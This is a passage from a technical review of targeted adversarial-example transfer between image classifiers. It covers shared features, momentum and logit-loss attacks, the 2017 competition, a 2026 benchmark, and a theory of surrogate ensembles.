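| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
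|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The changes to the images had an RMSD of about 2 levels out of 255, so the networks learned to recognise ordinary images from patterns that people can hardly see. With random target labels, an altered image may gain a trace of the target class's visible features, which could explain a little of the accuracy. Using the next class as the target rules this out, because visible features would then lead a network to the wrong class. When Ilyas and colleagues built this second set with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%.

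In a companion experiment, the researchers altered the training images to retain only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It classified 48.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when attacked with small perturbations, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images.

To connect features with transfer, they trained five architectures on images altered against a ResNet-50, with the next class as the label. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ordinary ResNet-50 adversarial images. The pattern held when they counted only images that received the target label. This supports the idea that shared features cause the target label to transfer as well as the error, but the evidence covers only five architectures and at most ten labels. An architecture that resembles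 ResNet-50 in some other way might also score highly on both measures.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are for other kinds of learning. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, networks should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Even so, for transfer between classifiers, it is enough that networks trained on labelled images tend to pick up these patterns.

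### Adversarial examples without shared features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find changes that contain no such features. He attacked one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while using ten others, trained from different random starting weights, as a restraint. The attack minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

where f is the attacked network, the f_i are the ten others, t is the target label and y is the correct one. It pushes f towards the wrong label and holds the other ten at the right one. The ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues keeps what several networks have in common, and this attack removes it.

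He then tested the images on a freshly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The table compares his attack with the standard iterated attack, under a limit of 8 levels per pixel value and under an L2 limit equivalent to an RMSD of about 11.5.

| Attack | Target label on the attacked network | Target label on a new network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
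|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 levels per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, 8 levels per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His images fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely made a new network predict the target label. A network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels and relied on the visible content instead, so its accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing. Ten networks were enough to predict how a new one would behave, and the ensemble attack depends on the same kind of prediction. But the new network had the same architecture and training data as the ten, so its behavior was easier to predict than an unfamiliar victim's.

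Nakkiran also gave an example in which a network is fragile even though the data contain no fragile patterns. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear rule could withstand changes of 0.9 in every pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

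In a reply published alongside Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They said his images fit their trend, since the images don't transfer and a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Nakkiran's images confirm that such single-network quirks occur. Dong and colleagues expected an ensemble to discourage them.

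The shared component seems to be in the images rather than in the networks' internal workings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on pixels with attacks on the activations inside image classifiers. The pixel attacks could transfer to other classifiers. The activation attacks harmed the classifier they were made on but transferred little or not at all, except for occasional partial transfer at the first layer.

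### Adversarially trained networks as surrogates

If blind spots reduce transfer, a surrogate with fewer of them should produce images that transfer better. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reached a similar prediction from a hypothesis about non-robust features. It proposes that many of them respond to small parts of larger, visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated statistical quirks of the dataset. An adversarially trained network relies more on the visible patterns, so changes made against it should also affect the small parts that ordinary networks use. In the paper's experiments, adversarially trained networks were better surrogates than ordinary ones for both untargeted and targeted attacks, as predicted.

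Further experiments in 2021 compared surrogates ranging from ordinary to highly robust, using attacks that aim for a chosen internal representation instead of a label. The images that transferred best came from networks that were only slightly robust. Each of these networks shared features with every ordinary network tested, whereas no ordinary network overlapped substantially with all the others. An ordinary network thus seems to use only some of the available features, and different networks use different ones.

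In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested the effect on a wider range of networks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and collected an ordinary version of each. The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower values mean more transfer.

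| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both groups, by 6 points against ordinary victims and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. The photographs were sampled uniformly, so the figures include some ordinary mistakes, but this does not affect comparisons within a column. The 35-point gain suggests that robust networks resemble one another more than ordinary networks do. *PubDef* (2023) offers some support. It analyzed 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images and found signs that the image changes computed on robustly trained networks lie in a low-dimensional space, though three images are a very small sample.

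Awad and colleagues extended the 2021 finding about errors in general to newer architectures, but they ran only untargeted attacks and so did not test the part about targeted ones.

### Why the error survives and the label does not

Coinciding boundaries predict untargeted transfer, but not which wrong label the victim will choose. Shared features alone predict too much targeted transfer. If an attack adds features of the target class and the victim uses the same features, the victim should output the target label too. On CIFAR-10, Nakkiran's standard attack produced the target label 52% to 82% of the time with a single surrogate. On ImageNet, the single-surrogate attacks of Liu and colleagues did so 1.6% of the time, despite larger changes to the images.

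Waseda et al. attribute cases where two networks make different mistakes to non-robust features that both networks use, but in different ways. The perturbation then moves the victim network only part of the way towards the target label.

A targeted attack has to change the victim's scores more than an untargeted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim gives a photograph a score of 12 for the correct label, 8 for the runner-up and 1 for the target label. If the adversarial change lowers the correct score by 5 and raises the target score by 5, the scores become 7, 8 and 6, and the victim wrongly outputs the runner-up. If the change moves those two scores by 8 instead, the scores become 4, 8 and 9, and the victim outputs the target label. A shift between 4 and 7 causes an error but doesn't produce the target label.

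This account, in which networks share features but weight them differently, is the one that predicts the gap. It also fits the ensemble results. As the surrogates agree more closely with the victim, the target label can overtake the runner-up quite suddenly, and in the ensemble tests the target label was among the held-out ResNets' top five for most images but first for fewer than half. The account also implies that the gap should be narrow between similar networks with few labels and wide between dissimilar networks with many. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit that pattern, but they also differ in image size, training data and the attacks used. None of these experiments varied the number of labels alone, so how much of the gap comes from having a thousand labels is unknown.

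How well targeted examples transfer depends on the attack as well as on what the networks share. Zhao and colleagues transferred targeted examples from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, so those two networks had enough in common for a chosen label to transfer, and a weak attack was probably responsible for some of the failures in 2016.

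## 2017–2026: longer optimisation and a different loss

Liu and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made on one network almost never make another network output the chosen label, and for about three years researchers mostly treated this as a property of the networks. In the supplement to their momentum paper, Dong and colleagues called it impossible to make an unseen ImageNet network output a target label using a single surrogate. The results of the largest public test of the period seemed to support their claim.

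### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a contest for attacks and defences from July to October 2017. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers gathered new photographs so that no participant could have trained on them, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. The 1,000 images, each with a target label, have since become the standard test set for targeted attacks.

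Participants submitted programs. Each attack program received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds per batch. For every batch the organisers drew a perturbation budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels out of 255, and they clipped any change that exceeded it. They then ran every submitted defence on every altered image. A targeted attack a scored

(1 / (|D|·N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [ d(a(I_k, T_k)) = T_k ]

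where D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, I_k is an image, T_k is its target label, and the square bracket is 1 if the defence d returns T_k and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore a targeted success rate averaged over all the defences. The untargeted score counted any wrong label. The final round had 65 targeted attacks, 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences, and a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong won both attack tracks.

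| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline supplied by the organisers | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| Winning attack, all defences | 78.2% | 40.2% |
| Winning attack, most resistant defence | 13.6% | 0% |

Probably little of the winners' 40% targeted score came from transfer. They reported that they had seen no transfer of their targeted images, so they attacked a few widely used public networks and relied on defenders having built on them. These included the organisers' own baseline defence, an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that its developers released this network after the first round, which let other participants attack it white-box. The winners gave it two thirds of the weight in their ensemble at the smallest perturbation budget and 4/11 at the larger ones. Their score therefore depended heavily on how many defences reused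 those few public networks. Every targeted attack in the contest, including the winners', failed on all images against at least one defence.

The time limit also discouraged long attacks. The winning targeted program ran 20 or 40 steps, depending on the budget, and took a median of 392 seconds per batch. Later attacks used 300 steps, which would have exceeded the limit several times over.

### Momentum

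A plain iterated attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the current gradient. The winning method also used earlier gradients. In the untargeted form, with n counting the steps and y the correct label, the update is

g_{n+1} = μ · g_n + ∇ₓJ(x_n, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_n, y)‖₁

x_{n+1} = x_n + α · sign(g_{n+1})

The accumulated gradient g starts at zero, and the step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every step the same weight. The decay factor μ worked best at about 1. When μ is 1, g is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step. For the contest, the winners also rounded the accumulated gradient to whole numbers between −2 and 2, so a pixel could stay where it was or move twice as far as usual.

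Dong and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. Ten ordinary steps fooled ResNet-152 on 16.2% of images, a single large step on 25.3%, and ten steps with momentum on 35.6%. The corresponding rates on Inception v4 were 22.8%, 28.2% and 48.8%. Dong and colleagues argue that an ordinary iterated attack ends up in small regions peculiar to one network, like the holes in the label maps that Liu and colleagues drew, and that a steadier direction carries the image past them. They also offer a simpler reason, that steady movement in one direction changes the image more overall within the same budget.

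For targeted attacks using six-network ensembles, momentum about doubled the success rates on ordinary held-out networks, at three times the usual budget. The gain was proportionally similar to that for untargeted attacks, but the success rates without momentum were almost zero.

Their test of the number of steps may have had more influence on later work. As they increased the number from one to ten, the transfer of the ordinary iterated attack gradually fell, while that of the momentum attack stayed high. This suggested that long attacks overfit the surrogate, and ten or twenty steps became usual. The test covered only untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds once the image leaves the correct label's region, but a targeted attack must reach one particular region, which can take many more steps.

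### Attempts with one surrogate, 2018–2020

Other researchers tried to make a single surrogate behave more like several. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly resizes the image and pads it with empty borders before each gradient calculation. Patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment no longer work consistently, so the attack has to find one that still works after resizing. The method averaged 73.0% untargeted success on three top defences and three baseline networks from the contest, compared with 66.4% for the winning momentum attack. Another method, translation invariance, smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, which approximates averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Most later targeted attacks combine momentum, random resizing and translation.

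Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the network's intermediate layers in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020). The attacker first trains small binary classifiers, each of which estimates whether the surrogate's features at one layer belong to a given class. The attacker then alters the image until the classifier for the target class is confident. If an image's internal features resemble those of the target class in one network, they might also do so in another. The study used DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 as surrogates and tested attacks at different depths. One of its measures, the targeted transfer rate, counts only images that already produced the target label on the surrogate, so a method that often fails on its own surrogate can still score well. An extension combined several layers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The method requires extra training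 data and a new set of classifiers for every target class.

Li and colleagues (2020) instead changed the loss. They noticed that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks during a targeted attack, and that the momentum term then consists mostly of old gradients and stops changing direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, calls this problem "noise curing". Their remedy measures the distance between the surrogate's output u and the target label v in Poincaré space, a curved geometry inside a ball of radius 1:

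d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The distance grows without limit towards the edge of the ball, where the target label lies, so the gradient should grow as the image approaches the target. The vector u is the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, which keeps it inside the ball. Li and colleagues moved v slightly inwards, because the distance to any point on the edge is infinite.

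They also added a triplet loss to move the image away from its correct label. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this loss compares angles, so the size of the logits does not affect it. It penalises the image unless the logits are closer in angle to the target label than to the correct one by a set margin.

The combined loss, usually called Po+Trip, is weakened by its normalisation. With a thousand labels sharing the sum, no entry of u is likely to be large, so u probably stays far from the edge of the ball, where the extra gradient would arise. Raising all the logits in proportion also gains nothing, because dividing by the sum cancels the increase.

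### Three hundred steps

Zhao and colleagues posted their reassessment in December 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2021. They argued that targeted transfer had seemed extremely difficult largely because researchers had tested attacks that stopped after a few steps, before they had converged. When they ran an ordinary iterated attack with the standard transfer aids for 300 steps, it transferred target labels well without any training or extra data. A loss that uses only the target label's logit improved the results much further.

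For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 72.5% with the logit loss and 42.6% with cross-entropy. On Google Cloud Vision, with an ensemble of four surrogates, the logit loss had more than twice the success rate of cross-entropy.

Their harder tests, with unlikely target labels or a budget of 8, gave much lower success rates. Testing with random target labels at a budget of 16 therefore gives a favourable picture of what an attacker can do, though far less so than the close-to-zero rates in earlier papers would suggest.

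Too few steps can't fully explain the 2016 result. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps, five to ten times as many as most of the later papers, and stopped because the loss had levelled off. Their attack used cross-entropy, with no momentum across surrogates, no random resizing and no translation. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy, a levelled-off loss may mean only that the loss has stopped giving useful directions, whereas it would normally mean that the optimiser has finished.

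### Why cross-entropy stalls

For the target label t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_j is the logit of label j. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1, and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every other label i

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit z_t has size 1 − p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target class. It is large at the start, when p_t is near zero, and vanishes as p_t approaches 1. The gradients for the other logits add up to the same size, so they vanish too. The logit loss, L = −z_t, has a derivative of −1 with respect to z_t however confident the surrogate already is.

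With only one competing label i, p_t depends only on the logit difference m = z_t − z_i, and 1 − p_t = 1/(1 + e^m). The table compares the two losses.

| Lead of the target logit | Probability of the target label | Pull from cross-entropy | Pull from the logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

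Once the target label leads by about 5 on the surrogate, a larger lead gains nothing there, but the victim may need a much larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both networks begin with a logit of 12 for the correct label and 1 for the target label, and that the gap between them changes a quarter as much on the victim as on the surrogate. To close the gap of 11 on the victim, the attacker has to shift the surrogate's gap by 44, which puts the target label 33 ahead on the surrogate. An attack that stops at a lead of 10 has shifted the surrogate's gap by 21 and the victim's by about 5. That may cause some other error, but the target label still trails the correct one on the victim.

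*Logit Margin Matters* averaged the logits of 50 adversarial images during the attack on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target logit's lead rose quickly in the first few steps and then stayed at around 10, while the highest logits all began to fall together. Po+Trip took slightly longer to reach a similar plateau, and its images transferred to VGG-16 only marginally better than those from cross-entropy. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing and transfer was much better.

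The small gradient does not by itself stop an attack. Write the gradient with respect to the image as

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_t) · ( ∇z_t − Σ_{i≠t} w_i·∇z_i ), with w_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

The factor in front shrinks, but the direction in the brackets remains well defined. An attack that used only the sign of the current gradient would keep moving, because the sign doesn't depend on the gradient's size. An attack that adds up raw gradients stalls because the large early ones outweigh everything that follows, and the accumulated direction stops changing. Dong and colleagues' version divides each gradient by its size, which should prevent much of this. Adam also rescales gradients, but its usual settings average their squared size over about a thousand steps, so in a 100-step attack like that of Liu and colleagues, the large early gradients would make later updates shrink too.

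The gradient's direction may also hurt transfer. Since the weights w_i follow the remaining probabilities, cross-entropy mostly pushes down the surrogate's second most probable label, which may differ from the victim's.

### Restoring the margin

In the same paper, Weng and colleagues proposed keeping cross-entropy but dividing the logits by a constant temperature T before the softmax. A loss that would level off at a lead of 10 then levels off at a lead of 10·T. With T = 20, a lead of 10 over all 999 other labels gives the target label a probability of only about 0.2%, so the gradient on the target logit is still close to its maximum. At such temperatures the softmax is nearly uniform, and minimising the loss in effect raises the target logit relative to the average of all the logits. This explains why their curves for T = 20 closely resembled those for the plain logit loss.

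Their second version needs no constant because it divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, so the rescaled gap is always 1. The target label's probability then can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the loss never saturates. The third version drops the softmax and minimises the angle between the surrogate's final features and the weights of the target class. *Logit Margin Matters* reports that these losses outperformed earlier ones on ImageNet and that combining them worked better still.

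The idea goes back to the margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The logit loss in effect removes the limit on that margin, but it also no longer pushes down the logits of competing labels. Weng and colleagues found that the logit loss substantially raised the logits of other labels as well.

### Self-universality and generators

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) optimises a perturbation to work on different parts of the same image. At each step, the attack enlarges a random crop and updates the perturbation to push the surrogate towards the target label on both the full image and the crop. A second loss term rewards similar internal features for the two. A pattern that the surrogate classifies as "sea lion" in every part of the picture depends less on what the photograph shows, so it should depend less on how a particular network processes the photograph.

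Adding the method to the logit loss gave an improvement that its developers call "not so significant". They think the logit loss outweighs the similarity term because only the similarity term has a lower limit. Combined with other methods on ResNet-50 at 300 steps, it gained six percentage points over object-based diverse input, which renders the image on random three-dimensional objects. It needs two forward passes per step, while several competing methods need five or more.

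Generator-based attacks do the computation in advance. In transferable targeted perturbations (TTP; Naseer and colleagues, 2021), the attacker trains a network that turns any photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. The training pushes the surrogate's outputs for altered photographs to match its outputs for real photographs of the target class, and to preserve the similarities between neighbouring images. It also applies the perturbation to augmented copies of the photographs. Such a generator needs real images of the target class and heavy computation to train for each class, the main burden Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (M3D) trains the generator against two surrogate classifiers that are pushed to disagree as much as possible, so that it can't rely on the peculiarities of either.

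Meanwhile, the older line of attacks on individual images kept improving. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) lists some of these attacks, including clean feature mixup, which randomly mixes stored features from ordinary photographs into the surrogate's internal features during the attack. The *Everywhere Attack* puts the target in many places in the image at once.

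### The 2026 benchmark

These papers chose their own baselines and often combined several methods, so their gains are hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods under the same conditions, with the contest's 1,000 images and target labels, a budget of 16, 300 steps for targeted attacks and ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. The victims were three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models.

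The published averages include the surrogate, which raises the scores of attacks that succeed only there. The table lists the surrogate separately and averages the remaining figures by type of victim. It also lists the denoiser that won the defence track in 2017 separately, because its results differ so much from those of the other four defences. Those are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which classifies noisy copies of the image) and two methods that purify the image before it is classified.

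| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three convolutional | Four transformers | Denoiser | Four other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
| Logit margin | 56.5% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Self-universality | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 0.4% |
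| Everywhere | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 56.3% | 0.6% |
| TTP generator | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| M3D generator | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 80.2% | 1.5% |
| L2T (untargeted method) | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

Logit-margin calibration was meant to improve on the plain logit loss but does no better here. Po+Trip does worse, as does feature-space fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished adversarial image using features from a middle layer and averaged 10.7% on the convolutional networks and 8.1% on the transformers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that both methods improve on logit-based losses, and conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits. Their results support this only for clean feature mixup.

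They also say that purpose-built targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted methods given a target label. Among the attacks that transform the input, however, L2T performed best by a wide margin. It is an untargeted method that learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. Three other untargeted methods also averaged higher than three of the four purpose-built ones.

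Part of the disagreement with the original papers comes from the design of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested each method alone, whereas the gains reported for self-universality came from combining it with momentum, resizing and translation. That probably explains much of its 5% result. The surrogate may also differ. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights for ResNet-50, which come from training with stronger data augmentation, and an attack tuned on the older weights may not suit them. This might be why the logit loss reached the target label for only 57% of images, even on the surrogate itself. That loss also tends to raise other labels' logits, which could contribute.

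The benchmark includes the ensemble attack that averages probabilities, which Wang and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues. The attack's results on the four convolutional networks suggest that all of them served as surrogates, as they did in the untargeted ensemble test. It reached the target label on at least 98.9% of images for three of them but on 40.4% for VGG-16, an imbalance expected from the gradient of the averaged-probability objective. Liu and colleagues' own version, which used a separate Adam optimiser for each network, avoided most of this imbalance. On the four transformers, the benchmark's attack succeeded at most 0.9% of the time.

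### Convolutional networks, transformers and defended models

The table below traces the history of the problem with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Small differences between rows mean little, because the victims in the middle column are Inception networks from different years and the ResNet-50 weights probably differ between studies.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception network | Standard ViT |
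|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 100 steps, RMSD about 23 | 1% | 1% | – |
| Cross-entropy baseline in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* | 30.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Logit loss in Wang and colleagues | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| L2T in Wang and colleagues | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% |

Optimisation accounts for most of the 2017 failure of targeted transfer between convolutional networks. Examples made on one surrogate now cause VGG-16 and Inception v3 to output the chosen label about four times in five, with smaller changes to the image than Liu and colleagues allowed. The same L2T method, run for ten steps without a target label, fools the three convolutional victims 93.3% of the time, so the gap between untargeted and targeted success has shrunk to about ten percentage points. A better-trained surrogate may explain part of the improvement. No experiment has repeated the 2016 test on its five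 networks while changing the number of steps, the loss and the random transformations one at a time, so the share due to each is unknown. The cross-entropy row suggests that steps and transformations account for much of the improvement on VGG-16 and very little of it on Inception v3.

Differences in design can affect targeted transfer even among convolutional networks. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, ResNet-50 gave the target label to 19.0% of the adversarial images made on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy loss, while Inception v3 did so for 2.3%. Fine-tuning the images in feature space and averaging the intermediate results raised these rates to 50.7% and 16.2%.

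The drop is larger for transformers and varies with the victim model's design. In the benchmark, the logit loss succeeded on 24.7% of images against Visformer, which borrows much from convolutional networks, 10.5% against Swin, 5.5% against PiT and 2.4% against the standard ViT. A year earlier, *Everywhere Attack* had found nearly the same order, with 16.0% for Visformer, 6.0% for PiT and 2.7% for ViT. Its own method raised these rates to 32.2%, 13.4% and 9.2%. Wang and colleagues measured 72.6%, 46.0% and 23.0% for the same method, which gives an idea of how much the set-up matters.

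Untargeted images also transfer less well to ViT. L2T fooled it 63.2% of the time without a target label and made it output the target label 41.5% of the time. So much of the remaining gap comes from a general difference between the two kinds of network, which affects untargeted and targeted attacks alike, and the rest is specific to the chosen label. Making the surrogate slightly robust, as in the 2021 work on shared features, can also narrow the gap.

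In the benchmark's targeted tests, all but one of the attacks made the adversarially trained network give the target label on at most 0.3% of images. The exception, OPS, is another untargeted method, which applies transformation operators to the surrogate and random perturbations to the adversarial images. It reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Attacks rarely succeed more often on a defended model than on an undefended one, so this result needs to be repeated independently.

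## 2018–2026: how many surrogates, and which

Most attacks in the 2026 benchmark optimised against a single network. An attacker can also use several, since public libraries offer dozens of trained ImageNet classifiers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, going from one surrogate to four raised the average matching rate from 1.5% to 32%. It remained unclear how much more a larger set would help and which networks it should contain.

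### Attacking as a form of learning

Dong and colleagues compared attacking several networks to training on several examples. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a formal theory, in which the surrogates are the training examples and the victim is the test case. An attack on a single surrogate adjusts 150,528 pixel values to fit one training example, so the image overfits that surrogate.

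To state this precisely, suppose that training a network amounts to drawing its parameters θ from some distribution. For an adversarial image x with correct label y and loss ℓ, Yao and colleagues compare two averages:

L_P(x) = E over θ [ ℓ(f(θ; x), y) ]

L_E(x) = (1/N) · Σ_i ℓ(f(θ_i; x), y)

The first is the average loss over every network the victim might be, and the second is the average over the N surrogates. An untargeted attacker would like to maximise L_P but can only compute L_E. If x* is the image that maximises L_P within the perturbation limit, the transferability error of x is

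TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

An image has zero transferability error when no other permitted image would be more effective on average against the victim models. The error is relative, so such an image may still fail on most victims if every permitted image does.

The error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E over the permitted images. The attacker's image does at least as well as x* on the surrogates, so it can do worse than x* on the full range of networks only if L_E and L_P differ on at least one of the two images. The same argument applies to a targeted attack, which minimises the loss towards the target label.

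### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues next split the transferability error into parts, first for a two-label problem in which each network outputs a single number, y is +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared difference:

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (mean output − y)² − variance of the outputs

They call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity, and advise attackers to choose strong, diverse surrogates because both terms lower the error.

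The advice does not follow directly from the formula. Both terms describe how all possible networks respond to the finished image, and the choice of surrogates affects them only through that image. Higher variance also does not necessarily mean that the image fools more networks. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two networks both output −1. Their average loss is 4, all of it vulnerability. If they output −3 and +1 instead, the mean is still −1, but the variance adds 4 and doubles the average loss. The transferability error falls, but the image now fools one network instead of two.

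The decomposition also applies only to untargeted loss. In a targeted attack with target output t, the attacker tries to minimize the average loss, which is (mean output − t)² plus the variance. Disagreement among the networks increases this loss and so makes the attack harder.

In a second version, which covers many labels, the average of the networks' cross-entropy losses equals the loss of their average logits plus a term for how much the networks disagree with that average. In the earlier example of four surrogates, three of them already fooled, the average loss was 1.17 and the loss of the average logits was 0.21, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.96. Averaging losses therefore penalises disagreement in a targeted attack and rewards it in an untargeted one. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, found that averaging losses worked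 better than averaging logits or probabilities. They mainly studied targeted attacks, although they used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

### A bound that shrinks with the number of surrogates

How far can the surrogates misrepresent other networks? Yao and colleagues adapt a standard tool of learning theory, Rademacher complexity. Give each surrogate a random sign σ_i, plus or minus, and look for a permitted image with high loss on the "plus" networks and low loss on the "minus" ones:

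R_N = E over signs [ max over x of (1/N) · Σ_i σ_i · ℓ(f(θ_i; x), y) ]

If such an image exists for almost any assignment of signs, knowing that an image fools the surrogates tells us little about whether it fools other networks. Nakkiran's attack found images of this kind for one assignment: it fooled one network while ten others still predicted the correct label.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the transferability error then satisfies

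TE ≤ 4·R_N + √( (18γβ²/N) · ln( 2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) )

where β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1 and γ = α/(α − 1). The quantity H measures how far the surrogates depend on one another, and equals 1 when they are independent. For fully connected networks, R_N is at most a constant divided by √N, and the constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights. Both terms therefore shrink as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of surrogates halves the bound. Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, making them less dependent on one another and, if the attack overfits, using simpler ones.

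The bound supports the direction of this advice but is too loose to be informative for practical ensembles. Even in the most favourable case, with independent surrogates, α = 2 and 95% confidence, its second term is about 13β/√N. The transferability error can never exceed β, so even if R_N is zero, the bound is uninformative unless the attacker has more than 170 surrogates.

Dependence between surrogates reduces the benefit of adding more. In a simplified example, Yao and colleagues suppose that f(N) of the N surrogates largely determine transfer, which adds a term proportional to f(N)/N under the square root. This term vanishes for large N if f(N) grows as slowly as ln N, but not if f(N) is a fixed share of N. A standard statistical formula illustrates the effect. If every pair of surrogates had a correlation of ρ, averaging N of them would be as informative as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)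 independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 64 surrogates would be as informative as about nine independent ones, and no number of them would match more than ten.

### Tests with 54 small networks

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained 54 models by combining six architectures with three kinds of training transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Three of the architectures were fully connected and three were convolutional, each with one to three layers of its kind before the output layer. The attack used the untargeted momentum method for 20 steps against a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset.

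The success rate and the loss both rose with the number of steps, as the theory predicts. The variance was about a tenth of the loss, so diversity, as the formula defines it, made little difference. In a second test, Yao and colleagues gradually enlarged the ensemble to 18 models, and the success rate increased on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the diversity term sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was only about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term.

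The second test does not isolate the effect of the number of surrogates. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones, so the larger ensembles also contained more networks resembling the convolutional victim. Both changes probably contributed to the result.

A small check on ImageNet used VGG-16, Inception v3 and Visformer as surrogates. Fine-tuning them with a loss that encourages sparse outputs reduced the size of their weights by 1% to 21%. With the untargeted momentum attack, the error rates on five networks outside the ensemble rose by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the weight size, so this is weak evidence that simpler surrogates are better.

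### From one surrogate to 64

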